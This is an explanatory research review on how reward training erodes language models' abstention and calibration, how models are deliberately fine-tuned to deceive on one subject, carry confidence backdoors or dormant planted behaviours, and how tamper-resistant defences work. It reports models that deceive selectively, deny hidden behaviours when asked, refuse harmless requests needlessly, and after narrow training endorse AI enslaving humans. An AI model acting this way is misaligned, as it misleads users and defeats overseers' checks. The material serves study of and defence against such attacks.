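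### Reasoning models outside mathematics

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and includes the vet's prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* also counts a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the missing weight, whereas Song and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know".

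On questions where they should have abstained, two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, did so 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. This decline appeared even on mathematics and science questions. A larger reasoning budget improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models. Tülu 3, the Llama-based series, provides more direct evidence. Its abstention fell during the final stage of reinforcement learning, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check.

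Reinforcement learning can lead a model to invent tools as well as answers. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues gave models tasks for which they had no tool, or only irrelevant ones. The models hallucinated tools more often as reinforcement learning strengthened their reasoning.

The models may still recognise that something is wrong with a question. In *AbstentionBench*, models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic by changing which outputs were probable, without changing how the model internally represents reasoning errors. These findings suggest that reinforcement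 learning, like ordinary fine-tuning, mainly damages models' ability to express their uncertainty.

### What happens to confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's confidence in its answers rose from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from answer to answer. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of training and found that preference training and reinforcement learning increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

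In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at different points in the reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, the second made its own attempts and learned from the stronger model's word-by-word feedback (distillation), and the third used reinforcement learning with the usual reward. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next words.

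| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. Before it started reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. Its confidence still carried information about difficulty, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than any other version's score. This measure is rough because it uses only the model's confidence in its first word.

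Confidence measured after reasoning was most useful in the reinforcement-trained version. Keeping only the most confident 10% of its solutions before taking a vote raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy in the imitation and distillation versions. Li, Du and colleagues found that the reinforcement-trained version's confidence became informative only once it had committed to a line of reasoning. Someone running an open-weight model could use this confidence to discard doubtful answers.

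### Penalising wrong answers

The most direct remedy is to score a wrong answer below "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-way reward that treats abstaining as a wrong answer. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult:

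| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention in Llama and nearly did so in Qwen. In Llama, right answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2, more than twice as much.

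The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Qwen's accuracy fell by four points, so it had become somewhat too cautious. When the models could consult retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. In Llama, supervised training on "I don't know" examples produced more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the three-way reward.

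In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version Reinforced Hesitation and vary the penalty for wrong answers. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. With no penalty, a copy almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the copies abstained on 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

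After about 80 training steps, the copy with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. The model seems to have first learned to avoid answering in general, and only later to answer the puzzles it was likely to get right.

On competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B, the effect was similar but smaller. Without a penalty, 11.4% of answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, with 87.6% of answers still right. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems.

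Those abstentions can be useful if there is somewhere else to send the question. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious copy first, then to less cautious ones until a copy answered. This method got 90.0% of problems right, with an average of 1.58 attempts each. A vote among 16 attempts by the copy with no penalty did only slightly better, at 91.1%.

Other ways of setting the reward have had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave points for abstaining, and found that a larger reward turned more wrong answers into "I don't know" but also reduced the number of right ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewarded models for explaining what was missing from an unanswerable question, and both abstention and accuracy improved. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) encourages abstention more on questions where the model's other attempts mostly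 fail. It beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is hard to distinguish from chance, with only one training run per model.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tried a simpler approach than changing the weights, which was to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested 11 leading models, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even where more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

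Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used open models to look more closely at why stated rules fail. Moon tested a rule proposed by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a stated value $t$. Answering then has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above $t$, so a value of 0.75 sets the same threshold as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. The main tests covered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three training stages, for a total of 12 checkpoints.

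The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold $t$ did. With $t$ at 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although it should have made the models more cautious. Abstention had little room to rise in that case, but it also fell by 5.5 points without the instruction, when it had plenty of room.

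Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but raising the threshold still changed its abstention rate on ordinary questions by only about 3 points. A model that often says "I abstain" may therefore be reacting to the words in the prompt rather than weighing its chance of being right.

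A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this let through 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. The "I abstain" instruction let through only 7%. But when Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the program did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. Like a content filter, such a program also protects only users who choose to run it.

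Abstention learned by training on stated thresholds was also fragile. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with two different thresholds. At 0.75, a threshold not in the training examples, the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding a request to keep the reply short raised this to more than 93%, so a harmless style instruction undid the abstention without any change to the weights. This was supervised fine-tuning, and a similar experiment with a Qwen model went better, so the result may not apply to models that learn to abstain through reinforcement learning, which should be tested the same way.

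Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a range of penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for separate copies that were each trained with a fixed penalty. For now, the reliable way to set a model's caution is to train it into the weights, but later training can change it.

### Whether trained abstention survives more reward training

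No one seems to have published a test of what happens when a model that learned to abstain through a penalty is trained again with the usual reward. This is likely to happen with open-weight models, since someone might download a cautious model and train it to be better at mathematics. Song and colleagues needed about 150 hours of processor time to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which a small company could afford.

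The closest evidence is discouraging, because the usual reward reduced abstention in Tülu 3 and the binary reward removed almost all of it in Wei and colleagues' models. But those models had not first learned to abstain through a penalty, and most of them abstained much less consistently than a model trained that way.

Reinforcement learning might erode abstention slowly at first if the model has been trained to abstain very consistently. With the usual reward, training discourages "I don't know" only when another reply in the group sampled for the same question is right. Suppose the model would get a question right in 30% of its attempts. If it abstains half the time, about 73% of groups of eight replies will contain a right answer. If it abstains 99% of the time, only about 2% will, and the other groups will provide no training signal.

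Erosion could also be faster, because a habit of answering that a model picks up on solvable problems seems to spread to unanswerable ones. Song and colleagues' ordinary training data contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so it could hardly have penalised abstaining on them directly, yet models abstained on such problems less often after training. Mohamadi and colleagues' copies differ almost only in the penalty, so they would suit a test of which effect is stronger. Researchers could train them further with no penalty and count the steps until each one starts guessing again.

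## Retraining a model to deceive or to misstate its confidence

In most of the cases so far, people damaged a model's honesty while training it for something else, but dishonesty can also be the goal. Published attacks have had four aims: making a model say false things in general, making it wrong on one subject but accurate on others, distorting its confidence without changing its answers, and planting a behaviour that appears only after somebody else fine-tunes the model.

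### General falsehood

*Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) trained Llama-2-13B-chat to be dishonest in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on wrong answers to true-or-false questions. The second also pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with dishonesty. Both versions answered simple factual questions falsely, and the second endorsed popular misconceptions more often than the first.

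The two versions differed more in open-ended replies. Ackerman had two language models compare each version's replies with the original's, on 20 morally awkward questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie. One of these prompts cast the model as a travel agent selling holidays at a resort with many complaints. On the prompts that invited lying, the judging models rated the original more honest than the activation-tuned version 81% to 86% of the time, and less honest 14% of the time. The version trained only on wrong answers did not differ significantly from the original.

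This test used 41 prompts, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to fail a true-or-false quiz without becoming much less honest elsewhere. Both versions predicted ordinary text about as well as the original, so a fluency check would not have revealed either. When reversed, the activation method made the model more honest than the original.

A model that is wrong about everything is a poor tool for deception, because users soon notice.

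### False answers on one subject

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem. They fine-tuned four closed models to mislead on one trivia subject (geography, history, science, music or films) and stay accurate on the other four. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive only if the original model had answered the same question correctly.

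| Model | Deceptive answers on the target subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

If one in a hundred of a user's questions were about the target subject, GPT-4o mini would give deceptive answers to 5.5% of all questions, compared with 4.6% if none were. A reviewer who asked 100 questions from the same mix would have a 37% chance of never touching the subject. If the model were wrong 92% of the time on every subject, the first two or three questions would probably reveal the problem. A benchmark that averages over many subjects has the same weakness, and the person testing the model doesn't know which subject to examine.

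Asking the model about its behaviour may not help either. Earlier research found that models can sometimes describe a behaviour they learned in fine-tuning, but Vaugrante and colleagues could not get their models to do so. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as dodging requests that might increase animal suffering. The models discussed the behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers when asked directly. Reading the reasoning would reveal the behaviour in these models, but many fine-tuned models answer without writing any reasoning.

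The deception attack had weaknesses that might make it detectable. The fine-tuned models answered in an unusually clipped style. The study did not measure how believable the false answers were, and one false answer in the training data named India as the world's smallest country.

Training on false answers to random trivia also made models more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity rose from 0.18 to 0.26 in GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 in Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study did not test whether toxicity also rose in the separate copies that deceived on only one subject.

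None of the fine-tuned models was open-weight. Open-weight models would probably be no harder to train this way, and no company could screen the training data. The researchers did test one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, but they instructed it to deceive instead of training it to. It gave false answers to 98% to 99% of the questions it could otherwise answer. When the researchers returned to the same matter later in the conversation, it deceived again in only about 8% of those cases. Fine-tuning might produce more consistent deception, but the study did not test its fine-tuned models over a whole conversation.

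### Confidence pushed down

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in four open-weight models (Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B) to distort their confidence. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question, but its top choice stayed the same. Without the trigger, its accuracy was close to the original model's.

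Suppose a model gives one of six options a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.02. After the attack it might give 0.20 to the same option and 0.16 to each of the others. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

which rises here from 0.49 to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. The model still picks the same answer, so an accuracy test shows no change. But if it is right 70% of the time and its confidence is always 0.20, its calibration error is 0.50.

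The attack succeeded on 100% of test questions in three of the models and 97.2% in Yi-34B. This measure is lenient because any rise in uncertainty counted as a success. The attack also worked on medical exam questions, though its success rate in Mistral fell to 57.2%. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from Mistral, the only model on which Zeng and colleagues tested defences.

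The attack made models appear underconfident. A user might then ignore a correct answer, or a program that withholds low-confidence answers might withhold nearly all of them. Underconfidence is harmful in these cases, but it is the opposite of presenting a guess as fact. The attack changed only the probabilities, and the study did not test whether the model's stated confidence changed with them.

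*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers attacks that alter the prompt but not the weights, and these too are meant to reduce confidence. No one seems to have published an attack on the weights designed specifically to make a model overconfident. Nothing obvious would prevent one, and an attacker may not need a special method, since ordinary fine-tuning on familiar material already raises confidence in wrong answers.

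### Behaviour that appears after a later user's fine-tuning

An attacker can also release a model that behaves normally until someone else fine-tunes it. In *Watch Your Steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues planted three such behaviours in small open-weight models: inserting a brand name into replies, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones with superficial excuses. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets, as an unsuspecting user might. The ranges below show how the results varied across those datasets.

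| Planted behaviour | Model | Before the user's fine-tuning | After | Normal model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1–48.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Brand name | Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6–65.3% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% | 51.5–93.0% | 8.8–32.6% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5–94.7% | 11.0–42.7% |
| Needless refusal | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 0.7–25.2% | 0.4–4.0% |
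| Needless refusal | Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0–21.7% | 0.5–6.3% |

Before the user's fine-tuning, the planted behaviours were about as rare as in normal models. Most benchmark scores stayed fairly close to the originals, though some fell noticeably. Llama-3.2-3B's score on school mathematics, for example, dropped from 68.5 to 56.4. Some TruthfulQA scores rose and others fell, all by less than five points.

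The attack's success depended heavily on how the user trained the model, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust. In Llama-3.2-1B, the brand name appeared in 13% to 44% of replies after full fine-tuning under the study's standard settings. With LoRA, this fell to between 0.2% and 9%. A higher or lower learning rate reduced it to less than 5%. The attacker doesn't control these choices, but a popular model has many users, and the attack needs to work on only some of them.

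None of the three behaviours is fabrication. Needless refusal was the hardest to activate, and the researchers think this is because most examples in users' fine-tuning data teach a model to answer. By the same reasoning, a dormant tendency to fabricate might be easier to activate, because those examples would encourage it. The attack would also be hard to recognise, because ordinary fine-tuning can make a clean model stop saying "I don't know", and a user who noticed the change would probably blame their own data. Fine-tuning a trusted copy of the original model in the same way and comparing the results would help the user tell whether the cause was an attack or their data.

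### Emergent misalignment and honesty

Training a model on wrong answers in one area can change how it behaves in others, which is called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to write code with security flaws. Asked unrelated questions, it sometimes recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

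Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did not become broadly misaligned. Those trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests, but they became more willing to deceive and did worse on TruthfulQA. A model can therefore pass a test of harm refusals after its honesty has deteriorated.

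Misaligned answers are not always dishonest, so Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty using part of MASK, a test of lying under pressure. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on correct or incorrect answers in the same field. On one group of questions, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. The scores were 55.1 for correct medical advice and 38.0 for incorrect medical advice. On another group of questions, training on incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty. When they mixed smaller amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data, Llama's scores on four tests of general ability barely changed.

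Hu and colleagues also report that very small amounts of bad data are enough to make a model less honest. Replacing 1% of the training data with bad medical advice lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MASK score by about a quarter of its original value, but Llama's by only 8%. Their second test, DeceptionBench, gives weaker support. With 2% bad data, Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so the difference is roughly seven answers and could easily be chance.

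Larger models show the effect too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports higher rates of dishonesty and deception in four open-weight models after training on misaligned data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the retrained model along the original model's honesty direction then raised the score to 74.6–79.4%, higher than before the training. The direction evidently still worked, which suggests that the training had mainly harmed self-expression.

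In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, in five grades from slightly to absurdly wrong. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest grade to more than 60% with the worst. After training, the model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this conflict between what the model says and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment.

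Their second experiment supports this. They trained separate copies of the model, each to assert one of 12 false facts. All the copies stated the falsehood, but some still strongly represented the true fact internally, and these were the most misaligned (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Training that led a model to represent the false fact as true caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

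An attack is harder to detect when the model has come to represent the falsehood as true, because MASK would not detect it and it causes fewer signs of trouble elsewhere. Screening the training data would not help much either. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset, because nothing in them was harmful to read.

The evidence that these models still represent the truth internally is not entirely consistent. As the trained falsehoods became more extreme, a truthfulness probe became worse at separating them from true answers, even though the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that the models' activations moved towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence. This shift does not measure calibration, so it remains unclear whether the models' stated confidence became less accurate.

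Researchers are still studying why training a model on a narrow harmful behaviour affects its other behaviour so widely. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf found a small group of directions, present before any harmful training, that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

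### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

Mixing bad training data with good can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the matching question about a road trip.

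Further training on harmless conversations had a similar result. After 10,000 such examples, models that had learned to write insecure code could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. An attacker who wants selective dishonesty might therefore get some of it without training for it, and a developer trying to repair a dishonest model might only narrow the conditions under which it is dishonest. Dubiński and colleagues measured misalignment in general, so it is unknown how often these hidden failures involve false factual claims.

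### Effort compared with removing harm refusals

No study has measured, under the same conditions, how much effort it takes to make a model deceptive and how much it takes to remove its harm refusals, so the available comparisons are rough.

Making a model generally dishonest may take about as little compute as abliteration. Ackerman made Llama-2 less honest in open-ended replies by steering it without any training, and found the steering direction in minutes on one processor. But steering had little effect on its answers to questions about popular misconceptions, whereas ablating the refusal direction suppresses refusals across a wide range of harmful requests.

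Making a model deceive on one subject requires fine-tuning, though Vaugrante and colleagues describe the resources needed as minimal. Their models gave misleading answers to 45% to 92% of questions about the target subject, while the models that Kabir and Tiganj trained to stop refusing complied with nearly every harmful request. This doesn't establish that honesty is harder to remove than refusal, because the models and tests differ and Vaugrante and colleagues did not optimise their training.

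Planting dormant behaviours requires the most from the attacker. Gloaguen and colleagues needed more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning takes, which limited them to models with at most 3 billion parameters. Theirs is also the only one of these attack studies to plant a loss of harm refusals alongside other behaviours. That loss was the easiest to activate, partly because ordinary fine-tuning weakened harm refusals even in the normal models.

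Training a model to give false answers can also unintentionally remove its refusals of harmful requests. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals even after training on the mildest false answers, although the training data contained no harmful requests.

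## Methods that make safeguards hard to remove, and whether they fit honesty

Anyone who has a released model's weights can fine-tune it, which can remove its honesty as well as its harm refusals. Several research groups have tried to build models that resist some kinds of training. Nearly all of this work aims to block dangerous knowledge or preserve harm refusals, but some of the methods might also protect abstention.

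### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which developers attack their own model during training. They start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training it to refuse. Then they repeat a cycle hundreds of times. They fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original model's weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

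$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is high when the attacked copies are unsafe, and the second is high when the model has lost general ability. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. The method treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the copy through 64 updates would take too much computing power.

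The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. To block dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to raise it only for the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded. Training the model so that its attacked copy spread probability evenly over possible next words worked better and kept the loss high throughout. For harm refusal, they used a loss that is low when the attacked copy still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

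They tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The middle columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where random guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best other defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
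| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The refusal version gave much less protection. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal result is the more relevant one for honesty because abstention, like refusal, is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge.

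TAR also protects best against attacks like the ones it simulates. An early version did not simulate attackers who train on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and such attacks raised biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Once Tamirisa and colleagues added this attack to the training, accuracy after the attack fell to 29.7%.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Ordinary safety training often leaves a model's internal representations of harmful material intact, so a little fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to scramble those representations before release. Their loss has three parts:

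$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability part keeps the model good at harmless text. The noise part pushes its activations on harmful text towards random values, layer by layer. The ascent part is the model's loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less probable.

Fine-tuning attacks raised the harmfulness score of an unprotected Llama-2 7B chat model from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. With representation noising, which scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful text, the score after the same attacks was between 0.08 and 0.13, and the model could still learn harmless tasks as well as before. The scrambling has to extend to the model's earliest layers, because the defence failed completely when Rosati and colleagues left them unchanged.

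Attackers can still break the defence with more data or larger updates. It withstood unseen types of harm from the source used to build it, but failed against a set of harmful questions from a different source.

### Models that become useless to an attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a standard for success that depends on the attacker's alternatives. If fine-tuning the released model for a harmful task works no better than starting from random weights, the release has not helped the attacker. They measured the attacker's gain from $n$ examples as

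$$\mathcal{E}^{n}=\max_{f}M\bigl(f(\theta,D_n)\bigr)-\max_{f}M\bigl(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\bigr)$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $f$ is a way of training, $D_n$ is the attacker's data and $\theta^{r}$ is a set of random weights. The defence should bring this down to zero or below.

Their method also simulates attacks during training, an idea TAR later built on. They tested it on a very small language model, aiming to keep it able to identify people's professions from short biographies but unable to learn to identify their gender. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to keep attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps at roughly the performance of a model with random weights.

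Despite the name, this model does not lose its other abilities when someone attacks it. The model in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) does. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the central part of its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\cos\bigl(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}\bigr)$$

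Each gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the direction of weight change that raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the cosine is close to −1, every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary ones. An attacker then has to choose between a model that refuses and one that complies but is no longer very useful.

### Keeping dangerous material out of pretraining

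It is hard to make a model recall what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the researchers removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then determined which documents containing at least two of these terms to remove. This version used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.

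The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the missing knowledge back, which matters for ordinary users. The same harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that disrupts the activations for harmful text.

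Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents supplied in the prompt.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data while also repeatedly pushing it away from the unwanted subject, which was medicine in their tests. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the missing ability took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

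### Sealing the routes of later learning

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from later learning a forbidden subject, even one it knows nothing about yet. They briefly trained a disposable copy on examples of the subject and noted which of its gates this training activated most. A gate is a unit that controls how much signal passes through part of a layer. They then trained the original model to keep those gates nearly shut on the forbidden subject while preserving its performance on other material.

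This works because of how training reaches the weights behind a gate. If a gate has input $u$ and activation function $\phi$, the gradient passing through it is proportional to the slope $\phi'(u)$. In the activation function these models use, the slope is 0.5 at $u=0$, about −0.03 at $u=-5$ and about −0.0004 at $u=-10$. A gate with a very negative input therefore passes on almost no training signal. The sealing loss penalises any selected gate whose input is above a negative threshold $\tau$:

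$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\bigr]$$

In the main test, the forbidden subject was facts about invented authors, which stood in for private information. An attacker trained each model on the forbidden answers for five passes through the data, and the table shows how readily the model then reproduced them. Higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Model | No defence | Sealed using different facts about the same authors | Sealed using the attacker's own data |
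|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

Sealing cut the attacker's success by about half or more when the defender had the same data as the attacker. A real developer won't have that data, and when the defender used different facts, sealing gave the two largest models almost no protection. The seal was also partial: in Qwen3.5-2B, it lowered the average slope of the selected gates by only about a quarter on the forbidden subject.

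### How defences perform in a common test

These studies used different attacks and measurements, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for safeguards that rely on harm refusal. Of the methods described above, it covers only TAR and circuit breaking, but it also covers several others with similar aims.

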